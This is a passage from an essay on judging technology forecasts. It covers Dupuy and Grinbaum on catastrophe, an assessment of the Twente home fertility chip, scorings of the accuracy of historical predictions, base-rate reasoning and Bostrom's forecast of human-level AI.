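The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy rejects the precautionary principle for a different reason. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) argue that nobody can choose a "proportionate" measure against damage of unknown size. They also criticise the assumption that more research will reduce the uncertainty, since scientists sometimes discover complications that leave decision-makers less sure.

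Dupuy and Grinbaum mainly object that the precautionary principle is based on a mistaken idea of what prevents people from acting. They think people often know that a catastrophe is coming but don't believe it, because they have never experienced anything similar, and that governments therefore wait until it happens. They cite the researcher David Fleming, who suggested that a community recognises a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist.

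They recommend keeping in mind an image of the future that is catastrophic enough to be repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it. They say people should treat the catastrophe as inevitable in order to prevent it. Their example is the head of London's police, who said in 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably succeed, but that his job was to make sure it did not.

This advice seems to contradict itself, and Dupuy and Grinbaum try to resolve the contradiction with an unusual account of time. They point out that a public forecast changes what people do. Suppose drivers who hear a forecast of an x-minute delay change their routes, and the actual delay becomes 60 − x minutes. A forecast of 60 minutes would be wrong because there would be no delay, but a forecast of 30 minutes would come true. They call such a self-confirming prediction a fixed point and think people should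 look for one when describing the future.

A forecast of a catastrophe is not a fixed point if people then prevent the catastrophe, because their reaction makes the forecast false. Dupuy and Grinbaum reply that the catastrophe must keep a "vanishing, but non-zero weight" in the future, which they say is not a probability. It is hard to see what else it could be, or how anyone would use it to choose between two policies. The police example doesn't help much either, because police have long experience of terrorist plots and can expect more, while Dupuy and Grinbaum are concerned with singular, unprecedented events.

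Dupuy and Grinbaum also differ from Hansson about hindsight. People will judge a drunk driver who skids across a pedestrian crossing much more harshly if a child was there than if the crossing was empty, although he behaved in the same way. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that later generations will judge our technological choices partly by results that we can't foresee. They may be right about how people judge, but this offers little guidance beforehand, since the driver doesn't know whether a child will be there. In Hansson's version of hindsight, one asks what a person should have done with the information they had. By that test the drunk driver was wrong in both cases, and he could have used it beforehand to decide not to drive.

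A more serious defect in the rule of treating catastrophe as certain is that nobody can apply it to every imaginable catastrophe, and some would require opposite measures. Dupuy and Grinbaum limit the advice to images of catastrophe that are "sufficiently credible", so people still have to judge plausibility before following it. Someone who then took the arrival of mirror bacteria as inevitable might support stopping all research on mirror molecules, however much that harmed patients, because almost any sacrifice is justified to avoid a certain disaster.

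The response to mirror bacteria also suggests that people can take an unprecedented danger seriously without pretending it is inevitable. Scientists, funders and a UN advisory board accepted the warning while the group still put the capability at least a decade away. But this was an easy case, because few people had anything to lose by agreeing and the solution was simply not to build the organism. The response is therefore what one would expect from Fleming's principle, and it is much weaker evidence of how people would respond to a warning against a technology that many of them already wanted.

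## Testing the claims made for a home fertility chip

Most predictions that ethicists have to judge are about technologies much more ordinary than mirror bacteria. In February 2010 the University of Twente in the Netherlands announced a chip that would let men test their fertility at home. *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) uses the announcement to show how one might check a promise about a new technology. The chip already existed in a laboratory, so the uncertainty was about what it would do outside one.

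According to the university's press release, van der Veen's *Reliable Home Fertility Test in Sight* (2010), more than 10,000 Dutch couples a year seek help conceiving. Doctors usually begin by having the man's semen analysed, and laboratories often have to repeat the analysis two to five times. The researchers expected home testing to be less awkward, make diagnoses more reliable and lower insurers' costs. A man would put a disposable chip into a compact device, which would show him only that the test had worked, and his gynaecologist would give him the result.

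### How the chip counts sperm

*On-chip determination of spermatozoa concentration using electrical impedance measurements* (Segerink, Sprenkels and colleagues, 2010) describes a glass chip with a channel 38 micrometres wide, about half the width of a human hair. Semen flows through the channel past two electrodes. At the frequency the researchers used, a cell acts as an insulator, so each passing cell briefly raises the resistance. Larger objects raise it more. On average, a sperm cell added 27 ohms, a plastic bead 240, and a leukaemia cell 1,730.

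The number of sperm that pass doesn't give their concentration unless one also knows how much fluid has passed. The researchers avoided measuring the flow by adding beads in a known concentration:

S = B × Nₛ / N_b

Here S and B are the concentrations of sperm and beads, and Nₛ and N_b are the numbers counted. Suppose the sample contains 2 million beads per millilitre and the chip counts 210 beads and 2,100 sperm. The concentration is then 20 million sperm per millilitre, which was the accepted lower limit for fertile men. Segerink and colleagues calculated that a count of this size would be about as precise as the standard method, in which a technician counts at least 200 sperm under a microscope. The chip could in theory finish the count in 12 seconds. In the experiments it handled about one particle a second because the researchers were checking the results against video. At that speed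 the same count would take almost forty minutes.

The chip's results for seven mixtures correlated closely with those from the standard method (R² = 0.97). In one mixture, sperm clogged the channel and the chip counted some of them as beads. The calculation divides by the number of beads, so such errors lower the result.

### Three claims in one promise

Lucivero and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim in the announcement: that the device would work (feasibility), that people would use it as intended (usability), and that it would meet a need (desirability). They recommend a different check for each.

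To check feasibility, an ethicist should ask who is making the claim, to whom, and what they hope to gain. Scientists simplify when they address the public, and they may be trying to attract funding. Among colleagues they have to defend their work in detail, so the ethicist should read their papers and visit the laboratory. In the laboratory, the fertility chip's open problems included fitting the sensor into an easy-to-use device and settling disagreements about how to classify semen quality. The researchers did not think the chip was accurate enough to replace the laboratory's decisive tests or to give a dependable result from a single measurement.

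The Twente paper, which appeared online twelve days before the press release, disclosed the test's limitations quite openly, although Lucivero and colleagues expected published papers to present finished facts and laboratories to reveal the doubts. The semen came from boars, which Van der Veen did not mention, and the researchers had spun it in a centrifuge and replaced the surrounding fluid. They chose boar semen partly because it was certain to be of good quality, whereas a fertility test has to work on poor samples. They used cultured leukaemia cells in place of the other cells found in semen. For each mixture, they chose the threshold between sperm and beads that classified them best, which a man at home could hardly do. The chip was mounted on a microscope and connected to a computer.

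To test claims about usability, the ethicist writes out the future that the developers imagine, in what Lucivero and colleagues call a "fictive script". The script describes where the man gets the chip, what he does with it, in what order and how many times, and what the gynaecologist should do when he brings the device in. The ethicist then shows it to gynaecologists, nurses, laboratory staff and patients, who know how testing works in practice. They may point out a legal or financial obstacle, or suggest a different use. Lucivero and colleagues imagined sellers in the animal industry using the chip to certify a bull's fertility. Writing the script also exposes an oddity in the original plan, since the device would not show men a number that many of them would presumably want to see.

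The claims that the chip was desirable appealed to privacy, comfort and lower costs, which few people oppose in general. But engineers might care most about accuracy, doctors about controlling the result, and patients about having a portable device. Some patients might claim the freedom not to return to the gynaecologist, while doctors might feel responsible for the quality of the test. A man who had to test himself for a month might not find the device convenient. Lucivero and colleagues present these conflicts as possibilities and report no interviews about them, so the example helps identify questions to ask people but gives no evidence of how they would have answered.

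### Promises as a way of winning support

Lucivero and colleagues accept Nordmann and Rip's call for reality checks but think it focuses too much on whether a device is technically possible. They draw on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about technology influence people in the present. A promise can attract money and allies long before anyone knows whether it will come true. Once a funding agency adopts the promise as a goal, researchers come under pressure to deliver it. They cite the sociologist van Lente's observation that broad promises can justify work on a technology "as such".

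The fertility announcement mentioned the 10,000 couples before it explained how the chip worked, so readers had a reason to want the chip before they could judge it. A purely technical check could confirm that the chip counted sperm but miss the possibility that doctors would distrust home tests.

This criticism is a little unfair to Nordmann and Rip, who had explained speculative ethics partly by the incentives of promoters and wanted to hold people accountable for their promises. Nordmann had also recommended vision assessment, which examines the values in a promise. Lucivero and colleagues add a more practical list of things to check. Their interest in motives needs care, however, because a person who wants funding may still be telling the truth. The Twente researchers, for example, depended on grants, and their chip did count boar sperm. An ethicist can use the motive to decide where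 to look for omissions, but needs evidence to determine whether the claim is wrong.

### Bold about devices, timid about morals

Lucivero and colleagues also argue that forecasts tend to overstate what devices will do and underestimate how much morality will change. Promoters promise a remarkable machine but assume that people will judge it by today's values. Technology has often changed people's values in the past, a process Lucivero and colleagues call techno-moral change.

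Their most striking example is the contraceptive pill, which contributed to the emancipation of women and, they say, of homosexuals too. By separating sex from procreation, the pill weakened one of the main grounds for condemning homosexuality. Someone who had assessed the pill only as a way to prevent pregnancy would have missed this effect.

The connection is believable, but Lucivero and colleagues give no evidence of how much the pill contributed compared with political campaigns or changes in religion and law. The example would also have been hard to use in advance, because a forecaster in 1960 could have argued just as convincingly that the pill would strengthen traditional marriage by letting couples plan their families. Lucivero and colleagues accept that history doesn't simply repeat itself, and want to use past cases only to suggest what might change. If the chip made testing cheap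 and private, people might come to expect a man to be tested before his partner goes through more invasive procedures. A man who refused might then have to justify himself, which nobody expects of him now.

The claim about timidity fits product announcements best, because people who want support for a medical device appeal to values their audience already holds. It fits the promoters of human enhancement much less well, since they predicted changes in human nature and often welcomed them.

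### Whether an audience can be wrong

Nobody can know whether a prediction is true until later, so Lucivero and colleagues borrow a definition of plausibility from rhetoric, the study of persuasion. A claim is plausible, they say, if a particular audience finds it credible. But by this definition, an audience that believed an empty promise would be right to call it plausible.

They answer that critics can compare audiences and expose what each takes for granted. Lay readers may be unable to judge the electronics, and engineers may know little about clinics. The remedy is to include more kinds of people in the discussion and to consider the history of earlier technologies. A claim may then seem more or less plausible than it did at first.

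This is good advice, but it doesn't fix the definition. Asking a laboratory technician is useful because the technician knows something relevant, not because it adds another opinion. The history of failed promises is also evidence, whether or not it persuades anyone. Even if every reader of the press release in February 2010 had believed that a reliable home test was nearly ready, they would have had too little reason to believe it, whatever happened afterwards, because the researchers had not yet tested human semen. It is better to call a promise plausible when there is enough reason to take it seriously, and to consult different audiences to find those reasons.

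### What became of the chip

For a while the fertility chip seemed to be getting closer to the market. Nanowerk's *To swim or not to swim* (2011) reported that Loes Segerink, who developed the chip for her doctorate, could now also separate moving sperm from motionless ones and count both. She had received a grant as a first step towards founding a company. The project's partners included the firm PigGenetics.

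Four years later, a Dutch medical thesis reported less encouraging results. Leene (2015), in *Gebruik van de (in) fertility chip voor semenanalayse na vasectomie*, tested a prototype as a way to check that vasectomies had worked. It measured beads well, but its results for boar and human semen didn't correlate with those from the standard method. Electromagnetic interference and shocks disturbed the measurements, and the prototype couldn't distinguish sperm from several other kinds of cell. The human samples came from only seven men, who would have had few sperm or none after a vasectomy, so they are weak evidence of how the chip would work for infertile couples. The failure with boar semen is more worrying, because the chip had succeeded with it in 2010.

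Segerink was still describing a home test in *Nano pioneer Loes Segerink* (2016). According to the University of Twente's *prof.dr.ir. Loes Segerink*, her spin-off company, Cellanyzer, planned to serve the veterinary market first and offer a test for people later. Kruit, de Bruijn and colleagues (2022) worked with boars on a related method for examining sperm, and one co-author was affiliated with two animal-breeding companies. In the University of Twente's *What if fertility testing were as easy as a pregnancy test?* (July 2025), Segerink still presented home testing as a goal, though some chips were on their way to becoming test kits. Her research group's University of Twente page, *Fertility chip*, states that the chip needs validation before hospitals can use it.

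Meanwhile, men could test themselves at home with other products. *Point‐of‐care semen analysis of patients with infertility via smartphone and colorimetric paper‐based* dates the first commercial home test, Fertell, to 2006, four years before the Twente announcement. By about 2010 the European Union had cleared SpermCheck Fertility, a strip test described in UVA Health's *Home SpermCheck test kit helps couples hoping to conceive better understand fertility*. Coloured lines showed whether the man's sperm count was normal, low or very low, and the couple could then decide whether to see a doctor.

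Later devices used smartphones to measure more. A review, *Simplified sperm testing devices*, found that some products were reliable even when untrained people used them. Home tests still can't do everything a clinic can, and a specialist quoted by Scientific American warned that they do not give a full picture of male fertility.

### Whether the three checks would have foretold it

| Check | What people could have found by 2011 | What happened later |
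|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The chip had counted washed boar sperm on a laboratory bench | A prototype failed on boar and human semen in 2015 |
| Usability | Animal breeders might want the chip, and men might want to see their own results | Cellanyzer chose the veterinary market first, and SpermCheck let men read the result |
| Desirability | Men might value privacy, while doctors might want control | In surveys, participants preferred testing semen at home |

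The feasibility check would have done best. Anyone who read the paper in 2010 had good reason to expect a long delay, although nothing in it showed whether the delay would be five years or twenty. (The boars are easier to notice when one knows how the story went.)

The remark about bulls was a good guess, but Lucivero and colleagues offered it as one possibility among several, and the semen had already come from a pig insemination centre. Such technology did turn out to have a use on farms. *A Mobile Sperm Analyzer with User-Friendly Microfluidic Chips for Rapid On-Farm Semen* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes another company's analyser, which measures boar semen in under a minute. The analyser uses a camera instead of electrical resistance, and untrained users got nearly the same results as trained ones.

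The evidence on desirability is mixed. The surveys summarised in *Envisioning a path from the Internet of Medical Things to improved fertility* support the promise of comfort and privacy. In 2011, the Progress Educational Trust's *DIY fertility test for men coming soon* recorded a worry that diagnosis without professional advice might do more harm than good, which is close to the conflict Lucivero and colleagues had imagined. There is less evidence that morality has changed. Segerink said in 2025 that most fertility testing still centred on women, nearly two decades after the first home test for men went on sale.

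An important gap in the method is that none of the three checks directly covers other ways to meet the same need. Someone who studied only the Twente chip could have concluded correctly that it was far from ready, and then wrongly that home testing was far off too. Hansson's test of alternative causes, which involves considering whether the same result could come about without the technology, would have drawn attention to the strip tests.

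Segerink has since made another promise that people can check in the same way. ICT&health's *Baarmoederhalskanker eenvoudiger opsporen met biosensorchip* reports that she is helping to develop a chip that detects human papillomavirus, an important indicator of cervical cancer risk, in urine. She thinks it could be an alternative to the current screening programme in five to ten years. About half of Dutch women aged thirty to sixty do not have the smear test, which she attributes partly to discomfort, fear of a male doctor, language barriers and invitations that never reach the right person. A urine test would help with the first two but not the others, and her consortium is already looking for ways to reach these women through community and religious organisations. Anyone judging the forecast should also ask how the chip performs on urine from women whose infection status is already known,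 and whether there is a simpler way for women to avoid the smear.

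## Scoring the hundred innovations forecast in 1967

To measure how often promises about new technology come true, someone has to check every item in a large set of old predictions, including the forgotten ones. The share that came true is the base rate for predictions of that kind, which a single case like the fertility chip can't provide.

The most famous set of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. The book lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. The list includes pocket telephones and home computers, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

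### Eight judges and a five-point scale

After the deadline had passed, Albright had eight experts score the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each judge independently marked every item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that had not happened yet, a 4 a prediction that was simply wrong, and a 5 that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent of the items passed.

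Under this strict rule, an item failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, because the average was 2.125, even though nearly all the judges thought it had happened. It would have passed if one of the seven had given it a 1 instead. The result therefore depended on how impressive the judges found a prediction as well as on whether it came true.

Albright also sorted the items into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, whereas no other field did better than 50 per cent. He suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers becoming steadily more capable and cheaper, and he advised looking for such sustained trends today. (The 2006 workshop on brain implants had only two measurements to extrapolate from.)

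The best-rated predictions mostly extended something that already existed. One was the pervasive use of computers in business, where many companies already used them for accounting. Another was television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. Satellites had relayed television across the Atlantic since 1962, so engineers needed stronger transmitters and cheaper receivers but no new principle. The judges also liked a prediction that lasers, invented in 1960, would have many applications. It listed sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding and several others, so it could still come true if any one of them failed.

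Human hibernation was among the worst-rated predictions. Nobody knew how to put a person into hibernation for a day, let alone for years, so there was no trend to extend. Using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation also did badly. The United States tested the idea in 1962 by blasting an enormous crater in the Nevada desert, but such explosions spread radioactive fallout that the public would not accept. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) adds automated grocery and department stores, which he considered technically feasible but unwanted. Technical knowledge was enough to doubt hibernation, but finding the problem with the other two required considering whether people would accept or want them.

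Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They indicated that they would endorse at least nine in ten of the forecasts, which suggests they expected about that many to come true. Muehlhauser considers a weaker reading, but notes that they described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83 per cent. If they thought the first hundred were more likely than that, they expected at least 83 successes, compared with the roughly 45 that occurred.

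### What other judges made of the same list

Albright's low figure surprised Andy Hines, who runs a university programme in foresight, and he went through the hundred items himself. He judged that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by the end of the century and that another 25 per cent were close. But Rantanen (2007), who admired some of the forecasts, counted only about 20 that had happened by 2000. Scores for the same list can therefore range from about 20 to 74 per cent, depending on the judge and whether near misses count.

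The people who scored the forecasts disagreed about what the predictions meant, though they presumably agreed about which machines existed in 2000. Albright's judges agreed most about items with a plain meaning, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which a new exercise class might satisfy.

### Military technology, science-fiction writers and world politics

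Several researchers have scored other collections of forecasts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, reports how the consultancy Arb Research scored the nonfiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored military forecasts and also summarise a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored probabilities that forecasters had given in 1988 and 1997.

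| Scoring | Sample | Horizon | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Average mark from eight judges | About 45% accurate |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Various | Comparison with outcomes | Fewer than half fulfilled or on the way |
| Leech | 458 predictions by three writers | 30 years or more | Right, wrong or ambiguous | Clarke 47%, Asimov 44%, Heinlein 32%, leaving out the ambiguous |
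| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts | 20–30 years | Ten assessors, with partial credit | Average of 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with dates | 11 years or more | Event had to occur near the stated year | 14% successful |
| Tetlock and colleagues | Nuclear proliferation and changes of borders | 5, 10 and 25 years | Probabilities compared with events | Far better than chance |

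The gap between 76 and 14 per cent comes largely from different definitions of success. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, was selling the system, or was using it even experimentally. A flying car would count once a company offered it for sale, even if nobody bought one. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A technology predicted for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26, so one that arrived after ten years counted as a failure.

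Kott and Perconti had at least four senior US Army scientists score each forecast. The forecasts came from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to assess and removed the caveats from the rest, so that "technology X might be available if research goes well" became "technology X will be available". Like Albright, they found that forecasts scored higher for technologies that gather or process information, with an average of 0.87, than for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles, which averaged 0.65. This is good evidence that the computing result was not peculiar to Kahn and Wiener's list. Their overall average is harder to interpret, because a forecast can score well merely by describing a weapon that armies are already developing.

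Tetlock and colleagues had the advantage of forecasters who stated probabilities. A companion paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives the results as AUC scores. Here, AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On nuclear proliferation over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. On border changes, the score was 0.86 even for the easiest task, forecasting five years ahead.

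These are very high scores for such distant events, but according to the companion paper, most of the questions were probably fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons, and a specialist already knows which governments have been trying. A high AUC also shows only that the forecasters ranked the cases in roughly the right order, which they could do even if every probability were twice as high as it should be. The results are good evidence that people can foresee some events 25 years ahead, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee inventions nobody has yet worked on.

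### Whether the record is "fine"

Open Philanthropy makes grants whose effects may take decades to appear, so its staff wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it "difficult to learn much of value" from past forecasting exercises. He also commissioned a new study from the researchers behind the 14 per cent figure, but its results were hard to learn from too.

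Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how often a weather forecast had to be right. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to check, and the actual figure was about 370. Some precise forecasts can't be checked either, because nobody kept the necessary statistics.

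Muehlhauser also complained that forecasters seldom said how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result if each was given a 50 per cent chance, but a terrible one if each was given 90 per cent. There is also usually no baseline to compare the result with, and a person can achieve a perfect record by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion.

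Kott and Perconti describe one small study whose results can be compared with chance. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions, or 72 per cent, had turned out right. Someone tossing a coin for each would average nine right, and would get 13 or more about one time in twenty. The forecasters probably knew something, but their score is less impressive when compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

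Muehlhauser's colleague Holden Karnofsky was more optimistic in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). People had told him that the failures of past futurists were a reason to ignore forecasts about advanced AI. He asked Arb to score the three science-fiction writers because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate predictions, so he was less likely to be picking people who had been lucky. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction.

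Asimov particularly impressed Karnofsky, with 10 right and 11 wrong among the predictions that Arb rated as difficult. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Of Heinlein's 18 difficult predictions, one was right, 16 were wrong and one was ambiguous or a near miss. Karnofsky concluded that people often get 40 to 50 per cent of interesting predictions right, and that their overconfidence is a separate failing. He thought even that record justified taking a forecast of enormous change seriously.

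The programmer Dan Luu got far lower figures when he scored people from Wikipedia's list of futurists. He gave Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. An admirer had credited Kurzweil with 86 per cent accuracy, but Luu checked the list the admirer cited and accepted four of the 59 predictions he could rate.

Part of the disagreement is about how to count near misses. Arb classed 171 of the 458 predictions as right, 218 as wrong and 69 as ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky left out the last group and got a success rate of 44 per cent. The rate would be 37 per cent if they all counted as failures and 52 per cent if they all counted as successes. Luu counts near misses as failures, but that can't explain the whole difference between 44 and 7 per cent.

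Luu also found items among Arb's successes that he wouldn't have called predictions. In one passage Asimov only asked whether computers might make sport less interesting, and in another he wrote that computers "may well" foster human creativity. Neither could have turned out false. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This gives an author credit for timing he never committed to.

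Luu's figures are also biased, because Kurzweil's boldest predictions had early dates. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Someone who makes such predictions will score far worse than someone who predicts that computers will get cheaper, even if both are equally knowledgeable. Luu replies that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions, such as the continued use of hearing implants, so the boldness of the failures doesn't excuse them.

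Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about how to forecast. Karnofsky expects today's forecasters to do better because they weigh evidence, practise estimating probabilities and work much harder on each question. Luu thinks this helps only if the probabilities come from detailed knowledge of the subject, and cites the accurate visions of the internet that Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s. He admits that choosing these examples from memory, after the executives had proved right, may have biased the comparison. Wise found that specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, whereas Tetlock and colleagues found that it helped with forecasts about nuclear proliferation but not about borders. Expertise seems to help when a subject has regular patterns that experts can learn.

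Karnofsky is right that the record isn't hopeless, but he concedes that he has no quantitative standard for "fine". The dispute would be easier to settle if scorers fixed their rules before looking at any predictions, and if scoring were easy enough to repeat. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The better model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out. This agreement is partly artificial, because the model was generally harsher at first and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's. AI models can make scoring faster, but someone still has to define what counts as a prediction, since another model found anywhere from 6 to 17 in the same article when Spicer ran it repeatedly.

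### Moonshine

Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared but that nobody in their sample had predicted, a limitation they consider more serious than any of these. Lists of promised inventions also leave out experts' predictions that something would never work. In 1961 T.A.M. Craven, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, saw "practically no chance" that satellites would improve telephone or television service inside the United States. Scientific American includes his prediction in a collection of embarrassing quotations.

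Collections of mistaken dismissals are as selective as a futurist's list of his own successes, because they leave out the correct dismissals, which aren't funny. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but names computers and wireless telephones as exceptions. Even so, experts' failure to foresee how computers would change people's lives was limited to the years before 1950, according to the abstract of a 2004 paper by Schnaars and Carvalho, reprinted by the IT History Society. Unusually, Wise compared forecasts of change with forecasts of no change, and found them about equally accurate, so a sceptic needs as much evidence as an enthusiast.

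In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". This famous dismissal was wrong, but Rutherford had excellent evidence for it. Physicists at the time usually split nuclei by firing charged particles at them. The nucleus repelled most of these particles, so the experiments consumed far more energy than they released.

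Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech in *The Times*. He later said that he thought of a way around the difficulty soon afterwards, while crossing a London street. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, and so on without any further supply of energy.

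If each reaction causes k others on average, a single reaction leads to kⁿ reactions in the nth round. With k = 2, the eightieth round involves about 10²⁴ atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. With k = 0.9, a thousand initial reactions fall to fewer than one after eighty rounds. A growing chain reaction therefore required an element for which k could exceed 1. Nobody knew of one in 1933, and Szilard's early favourite, beryllium, was the wrong choice.

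Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934. Fearing that Germany might use the idea to make a bomb, he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. German chemists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium could be split, and in December 1942 a team that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi started the first reactor in Chicago, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

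Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but he had no grounds for ruling out all the others. Szilard couldn't have given a respectable probability that his idea would work, but he could explain how it would work and what still had to be discovered. Secrecy was an easy precaution, and he could later reverse it. Every published scoring is also biased toward predictions that were made public. Someone who collected those of the mid-1930s would have found Rutherford's dismissal and missed Szilard's secret patent.

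### Using a base rate

Suppose an engineer predicts in 2026 that by 2059 many households will own a robot that can lift a bedridden person. She is 90 per cent sure, and she has a working prototype in her laboratory. Someone who has to judge her forecast can start from how often similar forecasts came true and then adjust for the prototype, using Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

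The likelihood ratio is how much more often such evidence accompanies forecasts that come true than forecasts that fail. If laboratories had prototypes for 60 per cent of the successful forecasts and 20 per cent of the failures, the ratio would be 3. These percentages are invented, because none of the scorings recorded whether prototypes existed. The base rate for Kahn and Wiener's whole list was 45 per cent, or odds of 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 2.45, or a probability of 71 per cent. Starting from the engineer's own 90 per cent would give 96 per cent.

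The result changes greatly with the comparison class, the group of earlier forecasts that one treats as similar.

| Comparison class | Base rate | Probability after allowing for the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's computing and communication items | 80% | 92% |
| Kahn and Wiener's whole list | 45% | 71% |
| Long-range forecasts scored by Fye and colleagues | 14% | 33% |
| Kurzweil's predictions, as Luu scored them | 7% | 18% |

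The choice of class matters far more here than the prototype does. Raising the lowest base rate to 92 per cent would require evidence about 160 times as common among successes as among failures.

Some of these classes fit the robot better than others. The robot needs a computer, but it also has to lift a heavy, fragile person safely, and forecasts about physical devices have been less accurate than forecasts about information. The 14 per cent figure applies to technologies that arrived close to a stated year, but the engineer would also be right if her robot came early. Kurzweil's record would be relevant if she had extended an exponential curve to get her date. A starting point somewhat below 50 per cent therefore seems reasonable. If she started at 40 per cent, the prototype would raise the probability to 67 per cent.

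Two people can still defend different classes, and each may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they want. They can guard against this by choosing the class before doing the calculation. They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If someone puts the robot in the computing class because its parts are getting cheaper, the base rate already accounts for the falling prices, so they shouldn't raise the probability again for the same reason.

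Sometimes the choice of class makes no practical difference. A hospital planning a new ward might decide that wider doorways for such robots are worth their small cost at any probability above 10 per cent, and every class in the table gives a higher figure than that. But if the hospital is considering training fewer nurses, it might want to be at least 80 per cent sure, and only the class that gives the highest probability would justify going ahead.

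## Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI

Nordmann's 2007 attack on speculative ethics included a short passage about human-level artificial intelligence, meaning a machine with the general-purpose intelligence of a person. The passage criticized a chapter that Nick Bostrom had published in 2006. Bostrom wrote that assuming such a machine to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argued that anyone who described the world of 2050 without it was making a big assumption that could well be false. He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility that people would build intelligent machines within 50 years.

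Nordmann objected that Bostrom treated both outcomes as equally probable just because neither was certain. He saw this as another reversal of the burden of proof, like the test for bias that Bostrom and Ord had proposed. He compared such reversals to the tactics of creationists, who demand a place for their doctrine because evolutionary biologists can't prove their own theory absolutely. He thought that people who accept this kind of argument stop looking for better information and start debating the consequences. One such debate had already begun over criminal law, which the futurologist Ian Pearson and others wanted to change so that courts could hold machines responsible.

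### What Bostrom had to go on

The passage Nordmann quoted is a mere possibility argument. It contains no evidence about computers, and someone could use the same words about mind-reading or a cure for ageing. But it doesn't imply that the two outcomes are equally likely, since a person who gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2050 could accept every sentence of it. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom himself wrote that the prospect did not seem imminent and that its timing was hard to predict. The comparison with creationism is also unfair, because biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution, and nobody had comparable evidence that AI would take longer than 50 years.

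Bostrom had given his reasons in another paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), which contains nearly the same passage. He divided the problem into hardware, software, and devices for input and output. For input and output, cameras, loudspeakers and robotic arms already existed. For the hardware, he used estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ computer instructions a second. IBM was planning a machine that would reach 10¹⁵ by about 2005. Reaching the upper estimate from there required a hundredfold increase, or log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings. At two years per doubling, that is about 13 years, so Bostrom predicted that the best supercomputer would reach the upper estimate before 2019.

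This forecast was very accurate. In June 2018 the American supercomputer Summit performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second on the standard test, although these calculations are not quite the same as instructions.

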